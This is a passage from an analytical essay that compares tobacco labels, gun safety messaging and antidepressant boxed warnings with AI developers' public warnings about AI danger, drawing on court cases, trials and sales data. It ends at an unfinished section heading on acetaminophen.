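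Research continued, and by 1962, when the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, asked a committee to review the evidence, there were more than 7,000 publications on smoking and health. The committee reported in 1964 that smoking was hazardous enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action." *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on a smoker's lawsuit, describes what followed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, wrote a rule under which companies would have to disclose on every pack and in every advertisement that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases." Several states began preparing their own rules.

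The FTC's rule never took effect. The tobacco industry got it postponed and then persuaded Congress to override it, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. The *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health," which mentioned neither death nor cancer. It barred state and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July 1969, any health statement in advertisements.

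This is fairly good evidence for a version of the capture claim, because the alternative to the mild label was a much stronger one that regulators had already written. But the warning came from the Surgeon General's committee, not the companies, which gained by weakening the government's response to it. They also kept disputing the danger while their packs carried the label. Someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a document quoted in Trinity College's *Fake News*. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* dates the document to 1969.

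In 1969 the protection for cigarette advertising was about to expire. The FTC planned to require warnings in advertisements, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering banning cigarette commercials on radio and television, and the California Senate had voted to ban cigarette advertising altogether. Congress stepped in again, on terms that were worse for the companies than before. The 1969 law changed the pack warning from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" and banned the broadcast commercials. In return, it barred states from restricting cigarette advertising or promotion on health grounds. The law let the FTC act after a delay, and in 1972 the FTC extended the warning to print advertisements.

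### The label as a legal defence

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942. In 1983 she and her husband sued three cigarette companies, partly for failing to warn her, and she died of lung cancer the next year. The companies answered that Congress had already decided what smokers must be told, so no state court could hold them liable for failing to say more. A federal appeals court largely agreed in 1986, and four others soon adopted similar reasoning. The trial judge then barred any failure-to-warn claim that relied on the companies' advertising or promotion after the first warning label took effect in January 1966.

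After a four-month trial, the jury found that one of the companies, Liggett, had failed in its duty to warn before 1966 and had broken promises about the safety of its cigarettes. It also found that Cipollone had knowingly taken the risk and was 80% responsible for her own illness, so her estate received nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 over the broken promises.

In 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the two laws differently. Seven justices held that the 1965 law stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring other warnings but did not stop smokers from suing. In the opinion that decided the case, four justices read the 1969 law more broadly, as barring any claim that later advertising or promotion should have carried more or clearer warnings. They said smokers could still sue over broken promises, deliberate lies or a conspiracy to hide the facts. Of the other five justices,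 three would have allowed all of the claims and two would have barred them all.

So a label could help a company by blocking part of a lawsuit and by supporting its argument that the smoker knew the danger. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, an article about later tobacco legislation, describes the tobacco companies as the long-run winners from the 1965 law, because of this defence and because Congress had stopped local action on advertising.

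It is less clear that the companies planned this. The justices noted that cigarette makers had been fighting lawsuits since the 1950s, and that Cipollone's appeared to be the first in which they argued that the labelling law barred a claim. If their lawyers had expected the label to protect them in 1965, they waited almost twenty years to use that defence. The protection also had limits, and in 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion, to be paid over the first 25 years.

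### What warnings did to smoking

More than 40% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, and just over 10% do now. Over the same decades, governments raised cigarette taxes, banned smoking indoors, restricted marketing and paid for anti-smoking advertising. The overall decline is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of warnings, and researchers have had to look for places where warnings changed but the other policies did not.

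Under the Fairness Doctrine, broadcasters had to present both sides of controversial issues. In 1967 the FCC decided that this applied to cigarette commercials, so stations that ran them also had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. A federal court held that the 1965 law did not prevent this. *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption*, a review that uses cigarettes as a comparison, reports that several studies measured the effect of anti-smoking messages and all concluded that they reduced smoking. The medium seems to have mattered. Another review, *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, says that the health scares of the 1950s, which spread mostly in print, had little effect on smoking in deprived groups compared with the population as a whole, but that those groups responded much more to the television messages of 1967 to 1970.

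These studies could not assign viewers at random, and smokers in those years were also reacting to the Surgeon General's report and to cigarette prices. When the 1969 law took cigarette commercials off the air, stations no longer had to balance them with free anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared too. Comparing smoking before and after the ban therefore cannot separate the effect of losing the messages from the effect of losing the commercials.

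Randomised trials came much later, partly because of a lawsuit. In 2009 Congress ordered cigarette packs to carry warnings with colour pictures of the harm smoking does. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the government's nine proposed images, saying that officials had not offered "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking. There was plenty of evidence about attitudes. Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 people and found that pictures did better than text on most of the psychological measures, but only one of the experiments, with 56 people, had measured smoking itself.

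*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) tested picture warnings with 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought in their cigarettes every week for four weeks, and staff put labels on the packs. Half the smokers got one of the existing text warnings on the side of their packs. The others got a picture with a new text warning, covering the top half of the front and back. The main outcome was whether smokers stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit.

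*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer and smaller trial in San Diego, with 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months, the smokers could order cigarettes from a study website. One group received ordinary US packs, another received packs with Australian warning pictures, such as a gangrenous foot, and a third received blank olive-coloured packs with only the Surgeon General's text.

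In the table, having quit means seven days without smoking in the four-week trial and thirty days in the three-month trial. A dash marks an unreported outcome.

| Trial and type of pack | Smokers | Tried to quit | Had quit at the end | Change in cigarettes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, text on the side | 1,078 | 34% | 3.8% | — |
| Four weeks, pictures | 1,071 | 40% | 5.7% | — |
| Three months, ordinary US pack | 109 | — | 4.7% | −2.0 |
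| Three months, pictures | 114 | — | 5.5% | −2.2 |
| Three months, blank pack | 118 | — | 3.5% | −2.4 |

The trials assigned smokers to groups at random, so every group faced the same taxes and bans, and these can't explain the differences between groups. In the larger trial, the pictures raised quit attempts by six percentage points, more than the 3.7 points that Brewer and colleagues cite for a national advertising campaign. That campaign cost $54 million for three months and led an estimated 220,000 people to quit. The pictures' effect on quitting itself is less certain. About 61 people quit in the picture group and 41 in the other, but all of them reported their own smoking, and nobody knows how many started again.

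Strong and colleagues found no effect on consumption or quitting, and saliva tests on 240 of the participants were consistent with this. This trial was too small to contradict the first. Only 16 people in it had quit by the end, and the margin of error easily includes an effect as large as the one in the first trial. Its participants had also said they weren't ready to quit, which made them harder to persuade than those in the first, and they could still buy ordinary packs elsewhere. Many did, and only about 60% of those given repackaged cigarettes got more than half of their supply from the study.

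The psychological results are more useful for thinking about AI. In the four-week trial, the pictures raised smokers' average fear from 1.8 to 2.4 on a five-point scale and led them to talk about the warnings more often. But both groups rated their likelihood of being harmed by smoking at 3.4, presumably because they already knew the danger. A pollster who asked only about the danger would have concluded that the pictures had no effect. In the San Diego trial, smokers with graphic packs thought about quitting more often than the others but smoked just as much, so a pollster who asked only about thoughts of quitting would have wrongly concluded that the packs reduced smoking. Polls could similarly underestimate or overestimate the effect of AI warnings.

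The researchers had also removed a quitline's phone number from the pictures because the companies had objected to it in court. Brewer and colleagues think the effect might have been larger with the number, since fear fades quickly and people need a way to act on it. This fits the research on fear appeals, where a believable remedy increased the effect more than extra fear did.

Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. Strong and colleagues cite a Canadian study that linked graphic warnings to less smoking and a study of 60 countries that found no link. Governments often introduce such warnings along with other measures, which makes the effects hard to separate. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* summarises a study of smokers in several countries, which found that both text and picture warnings lost some of their effect over time, though Canada's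 lost less than Britain's. This modestly supports the part of the distrust claim about repetition, but smokers may have stopped looking at the warnings without ceasing to believe them.

### When the seller gives the warning

From 1998 to 2002 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, ran television advertisements telling young people "Think. Don't Smoke." In a typical advertisement, a teenager explained why they had firmly decided not to smoke. The advertisements did not mention addiction or the long-term damage to health. At the same time the American Legacy Foundation, set up under the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with the states, ran a campaign called "truth" that attacked the companies. Its best-known advertisement used body bags to show that tobacco killed 1,200 people a day.

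*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the "truth" and Philip Morris campaigns through telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before "truth" began and one ten months into it. Young people who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-smoking attitudes. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not, and they were more likely to be open to smoking. A companion report, *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), lists the sample sizes as 3,439 and 6,233 and reports that the company's advertisements appealed least to those most at risk of starting.

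There are reasons for caution about these results, which campaigners often cite as proof that the company's warning backfired. The foundation behind "truth" published the companion report, and the foundation's president, Cheryl Healton, is an author of both. Also, teenagers who were already curious about smoking may have paid more attention to advertisements about it.

Following the same people over time helps with the second problem. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, used three surveys of 16,327 students between 2000 and 2002. Among students who had not intended to smoke soon, those who often saw the Philip Morris campaign had 76% higher odds of developing that intention than those who rarely saw it. But the campaign had no detectable link with the other four measures of intention, or with starting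 to smoke. Low-risk students who remembered the campaign well became somewhat more hostile to smoking. Students who often saw "truth" had 25% lower odds of starting. On this evidence, the company's campaign was useless for prevention, and only one of the five measures of intention suggests it did harm.

Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded advertising*, used television ratings from 75 media markets, rather than students' memories, to estimate how much company advertising young people would have seen. They combined these estimates with surveys of 103,172 students. Advertisements aimed at young people made little difference. Advertisements that told parents to talk to their children about smoking were linked to worse results among students in grades 10 and 12. Each additional showing in the previous four months went with 12% higher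 odds of having smoked in the past month, and with lower estimates of the harm from smoking. The researchers controlled for tobacco policies and other anti-smoking advertising, but companies choose where to advertise, so some other difference between markets could be responsible.

*What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* suggests two reasons such a campaign might fail: bare instructions provoke reactance, and presenting smoking as something for grown-ups makes it attractive to teenagers who want to seem mature. A simpler explanation is that the campaign wasn't meant to prevent smoking. The same study says that Philip Morris tracked press coverage and its own image but never tested whether the campaign reduced smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise* (2023) argues that the company wanted "to buy respectability and favor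 among youth."

Either way, these advertisements are a poor model of an AI developer's warning about extinction. Philip Morris told children not to smoke but left out the gravest dangers, while Altman and Amodei have described the worst outcome of AI and kept selling it. The campaigns do show that a company can get credit for an apparent warning without losing customers.

Cigarette companies eventually described the harm of their products frankly because a court ordered them to. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish corrections about the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine and second-hand smoke. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking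 Advertisements Among US Adults*. The companies spent eleven years avoiding these frank warnings, which suggests they did not expect them to increase sales.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 law

The 2009 law that ordered graphic warnings also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris supported the law, but its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act."

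Rivals reasoned that limits on advertising help whichever brand is already ahead, because a smaller brand has to persuade Marlboro smokers to switch, while Marlboro mostly needs to keep them. New tobacco products would need the FDA's permission, which older ones did not, and a large company could spread the cost of complying over more packs. Philip Morris gave more public-spirited reasons for supporting the law, including consistent standards for all manufacturers and a legal route for less harmful products. It was also trying to repair its image and deflect pressure from regulators through an internal project, "Project Sunrise," which ran from 1995 to 2006. *Compromise or Capitulation?* describes the law as one more bargain in which tobacco companies accept a short-term setback to protect their long-term interests.

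When the law passed in 2009, Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States. By the early 2020s its share had fallen by a few points, while Marlboro's was still a little over 40%. The market became more concentrated when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, but Philip Morris did not gain a monopoly. Its steady lead could mean that the law protected existing market shares, but it could also reflect brand loyalty, since Marlboro was far ahead long before 2009.

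For the capture claim, this case shows that a company's support for regulation can be read in more than one way. Philip Morris had a commercial reason to want the law, but many public health groups, which sold no cigarettes, wanted it for their own reasons. Philip Morris had also disputed the danger for more than forty years and publicly accepted the scientific consensus only in 1999, long after others had, so this is not a case of a company frightening the public into regulation.

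### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers warn the public about the dangers of their products, which tobacco companies hid, so a warning has a different effect in court. The jury in Cipollone's case held it against her that she knew the risk of smoking and smoked anyway. A developer's warning about extinction shows that the developer knew the risk, but the people in danger never chose to take it. Such a warning might hurt the company in a lawsuit instead of protecting it, unless a law made the warning a defense, as Congress did when it let the cigarette label block some lawsuits.

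Smoking also mainly harms the smoker. Robinson and colleagues offer a simple way of adding up what a warning does for the users of a product:

total benefit = B₁m₁ + W₂m₂ + B₃m₃ + W₄m₄

Each *m* is a number of people, and each *B* or *W* is the average gain or loss to one of them. The first group stop using a product that made them worse off, so B₁ is positive. The other three terms are losses. The second group should stop but carry on, and worry more. The third group give up something that was good for them, like people who stop eating fish altogether after a warning about mercury. The fourth group rightly carry on but enjoy the product less.

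For every thousand smokers, the four-week trial's result would mean about 19 extra people who had quit, and about 943 who still smoked and had to look at the pictures. Quitting can add years to a life, so that could easily be worthwhile. With AI, almost no one would benefit by quitting, because people who stop using AI are still exposed to its dangers. The warnings would still worry people, and some may give up a useful tool. Almost all of the benefit would have to come from what voters, governments or developers do next, which the formula leaves out.

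Robinson and colleagues discuss how producers respond, using trans fat as the example. Since 2006, US food labels have had to state how much trans fat a product contains, and a manufacturer that removes it can print a zero and hope to win customers from its rivals. Cigarette makers had no such incentive, because every pack carried the same warning whatever was in it. Statements that "AI" might end the world are closer to the cigarette label, because they do not help a customer tell a careful developer from a reckless one.

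The last difference is that researchers could measure the harm from smoking by comparing deaths among smokers and non-smokers. By 1964, a company that called the harm unproven was disputing a large body of evidence. The risk that AI will cause extinction can't be measured this way. It is a forecast, which people may doubt in good faith. A warning about AI therefore has to persuade people of the danger before it can move them to act, whereas the pictures on cigarette packs worked on people who already believed smoking was dangerous.

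## Guns: what raises sales and what safety messages change

American gun sales jump at frightening moments, so people who think that fear raises sales often cite them. People buy guns, unlike cigarettes, partly for protection, so frightened customers may fear different things. Some fear crime, and some fear that the government will soon ban the gun they want. People may also fear the gun itself, which can kill its owner or a child in the house. Only this last fear resembles the one that a developer's warning about its own AI creates.

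### Three surges

The United States keeps no national register of gun sales, so researchers count the background checks that licensed dealers request from the FBI before selling a gun. Some checks are for permits, and a customer can buy several guns after a single check, but the count still shows large swings in demand.

| Event | Month | Checks | Same month a year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
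| Barack Obama wins the presidency | November 2008 | 1.53 million | 1.08 million | +42% |
| Debate on gun laws after the Sandy Hook shooting | January 2013 | 2.50 million | 1.38 million | +81% |
| Start of the pandemic | March 2020 | 3.74 million | 2.64 million | +41% |

The pandemic surge lasted longest. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the FBI ran 3.93 million background checks, 70% more than a year earlier. *Firearm purchasing and firearm violence during the coronavirus pandemic* (Schleimer, McCort and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Americans made 4.3 million more gun purchases from March to July 2020 than earlier years would predict, an increase of 85%. The estimate excludes checks for carry permits. Checks fell every year after 2020 and reached 25 million in 2025, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth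 Straight Year in 2025*.

### Buying ahead of a ban

In 2008, both Obama's improving chances of winning and the collapsing economy could have led people to buy guns. To separate the two, Depetris-Chauvin (2015), in *Fear of Obama*, used prices from futures markets, where traders bet on the election, to measure how likely an Obama victory seemed in each month of the campaign, before he had any power to change the law. Gun purchases responded strongly to these odds, more so than to the worsening economy. Depetris-Chauvin found robust evidence that fear of gun control was part of the reason, and less conclusive evidence for racial prejudice. The surge also seems to have permanently increased the number of guns in circulation, rather than just bringing forward later purchases.

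Demand fell when the threat of new laws receded. Background checks dropped by 8% in 2017, Donald Trump's first year in office, and gun industry experts said this was partly because buyers worried less about new rules, according to The Daily Signal's *Gun Sales Have Fallen Since Obama Left Office* (2017). A manager at a Texas rifle company credited Obama with driving gun sales.

The Sandy Hook case is harder to interpret because it involved both a massacre and a political fight. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at an elementary school in Connecticut. Obama called for new gun laws, but the debate ended the following April without one being passed. Levine and McKnight (2017), in *Firearms and accidental deaths*, studied the months in between. According to Wellesley College's *Wellesley Faculty Find that a Jump in Gun Sales* (2017), they first looked at Google searches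 for "buy gun" and "clean gun," which surged after the shooting, especially when Obama spoke about legislation. Searches changed with each major development in the debate, including its end, which suggests that people were reacting to the proposed laws as well as to the killings.

Levine and McKnight then estimated from background checks that Americans bought 3 million more guns than usual in those four months. Accidental gun deaths rose at the same time, and rose more in states where sales had risen more. They attribute about 60 extra deaths to the surge, 20 of them among children. That was an increase of 27% overall and 64% among children.

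The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, objected in *The Science of Selling Gun Control* (NRA-ILA, 2017) that Levine and McKnight picked five months out of eight years of data. Sales surged in those months, so the choice was hardly arbitrary, but with so few deaths the estimate could easily be off by a good deal. Laqueur, Kagawa and colleagues made a similar comparison between 499 Californian cities in *The impact of spikes in handgun acquisitions on firearm-related harms* (2019). They linked the state's 36,142 extra handguns to about 290 extra injuries over the following year, with a margin of error from zero to 616, and detected no increase in deaths.

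Few of the people who bought guns after Sandy Hook seem to have just bought sooner than they otherwise would have. From June to September 2013 the FBI ran only about 200,000 fewer background checks than in the same months of 2012, far too few to offset 3 million extra sales. Levine told WGBH (2017) that when politicians discuss a gun law but never pass it, they cause the harms of the discussion without the possible benefits of the law.

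Virginia was an even clearer case in 2026. In January, legislators introduced bills to ban the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and pistols, and the ban was due to start on 1 July. *Virginia MSR Ban Fizzles While Sales Boom* (Keane, 2026), written for the gun industry's trade body, reports that background checks in January were 26% higher than a year earlier. The gap grew every month, reaching 103% in May and 241% in June, when there were 123,699 checks, compared with 36,217 the previous June. *Virginia, Rhode Island Gun Sales Soared More Than 200 Percent* (Edwards, 2026) reports that June checks rose by 201% in Rhode Island, where a ban started on the same day, while the national total rose by 12%.

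The trade body would like people to believe that bans fail, but the FBI's unadjusted figures, reported by Fox News, also show Virginia's background checks doubling in May. A nationwide fear of crime would have raised sales everywhere, so it can't explain why they more than tripled in two states with a deadline. Virginia's ban was in effect only briefly. Later in July an injunction blocked it statewide and shops resumed sales (Kiser, 2026, *Virginia Gun Shops Resume Assault-Style Weapon and Magazine Sales After Statewide Injunction*).

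Fear of regulation can also make regulation less likely. After the 2008 surge in sales, many state legislatures loosened their gun laws. *Influence of pro-firearms group in state legislatures depends on citizens' demand* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes research that found the NRA's election spending had more influence in states where sales had surged. The NRA had portrayed Obama as uniquely hostile to gun rights, so the alarming message here came from opponents of regulation and was about the government.

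### Fear of crime

After a mass shooting, people hear about the killings and about calls for stricter laws in the same week. Porfiri, Barak-Ventura and Ruiz Marín (2020), in *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations*, tried to separate the two influences with a measure called transfer entropy. Let Y be the number of background checks, X the number of newspaper articles about gun control, and Z the other possible influences, such as articles about shootings. Then

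transfer entropy = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Zₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ, Zₜ)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about next month's checks once one knows whatever is to the right of the bar. If the articles about gun control make next month's checks easier to predict, the second term is smaller than the first and the result is above zero.

Using monthly data from 1999 to 2017, Porfiri and colleagues found that coverage of gun control helped predict gun purchases, both in states with strict gun laws and those with loose ones. Neither mass shootings nor coverage of shootings helped predict purchases.

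Monthly data could miss fear that lasts only a few days. *How advocacy groups on Twitter and media coverage can drive US firearm acquisition* (Slote, Daley and colleagues, 2025) therefore used daily counts from 2012 to the end of 2019, and tracked articles in ten newspapers and tweets about guns from 20 advocacy groups. Coverage of gun laws again influenced purchases, but so did coverage of violent crime and tweets from groups that oppose regulation. Neither coverage of mass shootings nor tweets from groups that favour regulation had a detectable short-term effect.

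With either method, two things that share a cause can look as if one caused the other. For example, an approaching election might lead to both more articles about gun laws and more gun sales. Still, the results fit the evidence from Virginia, where the timing and location of the surge suggest that the ban caused it.

The evidence on fear of violence is more mixed. Porfiri and colleagues cite a study that found handgun sales around San Bernardino, California, rose by 50% after the Sandy Hook shooting and by 85% after a mass shooting in San Bernardino itself. We would expect this pattern if people were buying guns for protection. But in *A Time-Series Analysis of Firearm Purchasing After Mass Shooting Events*, Liu and Wiebe (2019) found 48 major shootings associated with a change in purchases, and in 22 of them the change was a decrease. Shootings with heavy news coverage were more likely to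 be associated with an increase in handgun purchases.

Fear of disorder probably mattered most in 2020. *Public Concern About Violence, Firearms, and the COVID-19 Pandemic in California* (Kravitz-Wirtz, Aubel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,870 adults, of whom only about a dozen had acquired a gun because of the pandemic. About 76% of that group named lawlessness as a reason, 56% the release of prisoners, 49% the government going too far and 31% the closure of gun stores. With so few respondents, the true figure for lawlessness could be anywhere from 28% to 96%. About a third of buyers in the early pandemic were also new owners, according to *Political violence, racial violence, and new gun ownership*. They had no collection to add to before a ban, though some of them may have been buying while they still could.

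Opinion polls can miss these effects. For *The impact of the Orlando mass shooting on fear of victimization*, Stroebe, Leander and Kruglanski (2017) surveyed gun owners and non-owners just before and just after the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando, Florida. Neither group became more likely to say they would buy a gun. Stroebe and colleagues conclude that the people who buy guns after a shooting are probably an unusual minority, too small to show up in a survey of the public.

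None of these studies tested whether fear of the gun itself raises sales, so they can't rule it out. But Kim Witte's model of fear appeals suggests why the other fears should raise sales more. A person who is afraid of burglars can buy a gun, and a person who is afraid of a ban can buy one before the deadline. In both cases, buying a gun is an easy remedy. For someone who is afraid of having a gun in the house, the remedy is to lock it up, get rid of it or never buy it.

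### Telling owners that a gun is dangerous

Public health researchers warn owners that a gun at home makes suicide and accidental shootings more likely, and usually ask them to store it locked and unloaded. *Optimism Bias Among Gun Owners*, by Aubel, Wintemute and colleagues, found that the most common view among the owners surveyed was that a gun simply makes a home safer. Owners who saw some risk, even if only for their neighbours, more often took precautions and supported measures to prevent injuries. This doesn't show that changing owners' beliefs would change how they store their guns, because cautious people may be more likely both to see a risk and to take precautions.

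Gun owners also weigh a warning about suicide against their reason for owning the gun. *Firearm Storage and the Perceived Risks and Value of Firearms* suggests that when people decide how to store a gun, its perceived usefulness against an intruder may outweigh the perceived risk of suicide. Slote and colleagues mention a related finding by Will Hauser and Gary Kleck that buying a gun did not make people less afraid of crime, but the idea of giving it up made them more afraid.

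Messages that make modest requests of gun owners have had some success in experiments. Anestis, Bryan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Safe Firearm Storage Messaging*, showed various messages to 367 gun-owning members of the US military who did not favour safe storage. Several versions made them more open to it. Openness improved more consistently for devices such as locks at home than for storing guns elsewhere, such as with a dealer, which would leave the owner without a gun at hand. Fuzzell, Dodd and colleagues (2022), in *An informed approach to the development of primary care pediatric firearm safety messages*, showed 104 gun-owning parents six videos, including one that relied on fear and one that relied on a pediatrician's authority. Both experiments measured what owners were willing to do, not whether they later locked up their guns. They also could not show whether a warning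 deters people from buying a first gun, because every participant already had one at home.

Owners may also judge a warning by who gives it. In *Beyond Locks and Lectures*, a study of 32 rural parents, the messengers parents trusted included gun dealers and safety instructors. The dealers interviewed for *Toward Tailored and Targeted Communication for the Promotion of Firearm Safety* advised against language that demonises guns, and often compared guns to household tools or cars. Interviews only show whom people say they would believe, and dealers have an obvious reason to prefer a message that is friendly to guns. Still, gun owners may trust safety advice from someone who sells guns because the seller clearly has nothing against guns.

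However, sharing an audience's values may not be enough. *The effectiveness of value-based messages to engage gun owners on firearm policies* describes a message for owners who were already active in defending gun rights. It praised the constitutional right to own guns before asking them to support universal background checks. Their support for the checks did not change, but they became more favourable to keeping guns from people who are a risk to themselves or others. They may have heard so much about background checks that they had already made up their minds. Reactance would also explain why the message raised support for a general principle but not for a policy with a familiar name, and the result can't show which explanation is right.

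### The Smith & Wesson boycott

In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gunmaker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several state and local governments. The company promised to fit locks and other child-safety devices to its guns and to put "smart gun" technology in new handgun designs, according to HUD (2000), the federal housing department. New guns would not take magazines of more than ten rounds, and dealers would have to apply background checks more strictly. HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* reports that the company got immunity from pending lawsuits in exchange.

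Three days later the NRA attacked the deal, saying it would ration gun sales and force the company to include "anti-gun propaganda" with every firearm (NRA-ILA 2000). Gun owners began a boycott that almost bankrupted Smith & Wesson, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*. Background checks nationwide fell 6.5% that year, so a weaker market can explain only a small part of the company's trouble. Smith & Wesson later abandoned the pledge and its sales recovered.

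Smith & Wesson seems to have given up very little in the agreement. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, called the agreement a sham after the company published its own interpretation of the terms. The group's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* points out that the company was already supplying trigger locks with all its handguns. If the guns had hardly changed, customers were mainly punishing the company for siding with the government.

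Some opponents also suspected a version of regulatory capture. *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* argues that the agreement's terms would affect Smith & Wesson only moderately but would destroy several smaller competitors, and even Glock, if governments imposed them on every gunmaker. That would have given Smith & Wesson a real advantage, but the boycott showed other gunmakers the risk of signing.

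### What carries over to AI

The gun evidence supports a narrower claim about demand than critics usually make about AI. Frightened people buy a product if it seems to protect them, or if they think they are about to lose the chance to buy it. A company may buy AI because it fears a competitor that already uses it, and a government may pay for AI because it fears another country. Neither needs to believe that AI could cause human extinction. A danger warning could add to this demand by convincing them that AI is powerful enough for a rival to use against them, but so could an impressive demonstration that doesn't mention danger.

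The fear of being shut out by a rule applies less well to AI. A Virginian who bought a rifle on 30 June still had it when the rule took effect on 1 July, but most customers use AI over the internet, so a subscription bought the day before a ban would be useless the day after. People could still stockpile chips or download models to run themselves, and developers could hurry to release a model before a rule took effect. If a legislature set a date for such a rule, researchers could check whether chip orders and downloads jumped just before it, and whether they jumped less in places the rule didn't cover. A developer's call for a slowdown might start a similar rush if customers took it as a sign that restrictions were coming, but they would be reacting to the expected restrictions rather than the danger.

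Switching between AI models is easy, so a developer that accepts limits could also lose customers, as Smith & Wesson did. But Smith & Wesson's customers saw the agreement as an attack on a constitutional right, and the NRA was ready to organise them. Few people feel that way about a chatbot, so customers who leave a cautious developer would probably do so mostly because its product does less than a competitor's.

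## Medicines: boxed warnings and side effects read out in adverts

A warning about a medicine can do harm by frightening away patients who would be better off taking it, whereas nearly every smoker benefits from quitting. Most patients hear warnings about prescription drugs through their doctors, who decide how seriously to take them. In the United States, drug companies must name side effects in the same adverts that promote the drug. These adverts are the closest parallel to a developer promoting AI and warning about it at the same time.

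### The antidepressant warning

In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might make people under 18 more likely to think about suicide or attempt it. In 2004 it added a boxed warning, the most serious kind it puts on a drug's label. From January 2005 it required the box on the labels of all antidepressants and in their television and print advertising, according to The Hospitalist. In May 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24.

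The agency was relying on randomised trials. In these trials, suicidal thoughts and behaviour were about twice as common among children and adolescents on antidepressants as among those on a placebo, though nobody died by suicide, as *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* notes. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely but did not tell them to stop prescribing.

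Many doctors prescribed less anyway. *Duty to Warn*, an article that defends the warning, describes a study in which depressed young people were getting 10% fewer antidepressant prescriptions by June 2007 than expected from earlier trends. In another study it discusses, antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* reports a similar pattern in the Netherlands and Britain for SSRIs, the most widely used antidepressants. Use changed during periods of heavy press coverage, but the falls were temporary and use doubled between 2000 and 2010.

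Researchers disagree about whether suicide attempts rose after the warnings. In 2014 Christine Lu and colleagues reported in the BMJ that antidepressant use among young people in 11 US health plans had fallen after the warnings, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs had risen and deaths by suicide had not changed. They used poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts because medical records often don't show whether an injury was deliberate. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected in the same journal that poisonings were a poor stand-in and that other national data showed no matching rise in attempts. Some poisonings are accidents, and many people who attempt suicide use other methods.

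Ten years later, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of depression and suicide after the warnings, 11 of which met its standards for research design. Those 11 pointed to less mental health care, including fewer diagnoses of depression, and to more drug poisonings and suicide deaths.

Defenders of the warning see some of the same changes as improvements. *Duty to Warn* reports that young people newly diagnosed with depression became more likely to get psychotherapy. Total care could still have fallen, because this comparison leaves out young people who were never diagnosed. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) adds that opponents of the warning had misleadingly used ecological studies, which compare trends in whole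 populations. If prescriptions fall in a country while suicides rise, the people who died may still have been taking the drugs. The 2024 review partly answers this objection by leaving out studies with weak designs, but poisonings are an imperfect measure of suicide attempts even in a well-designed study.

Researchers know least about whether the warnings led doctors to monitor their patients more closely, which was the effect the FDA wanted. The review found only one study of this, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Stephen Soumerai still concluded that keeping the warnings "may result in more harms than benefits."

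It is fairly clear that the warnings and press coverage together reduced prescribing for a few years, but less clear that this led to more suicide attempts. The FDA asked for closer supervision, but many doctors found it simpler to avoid the drug. A hospital told that AI needs careful oversight might likewise drop a useful tool instead of paying for the oversight.

### The acetaminophen warning

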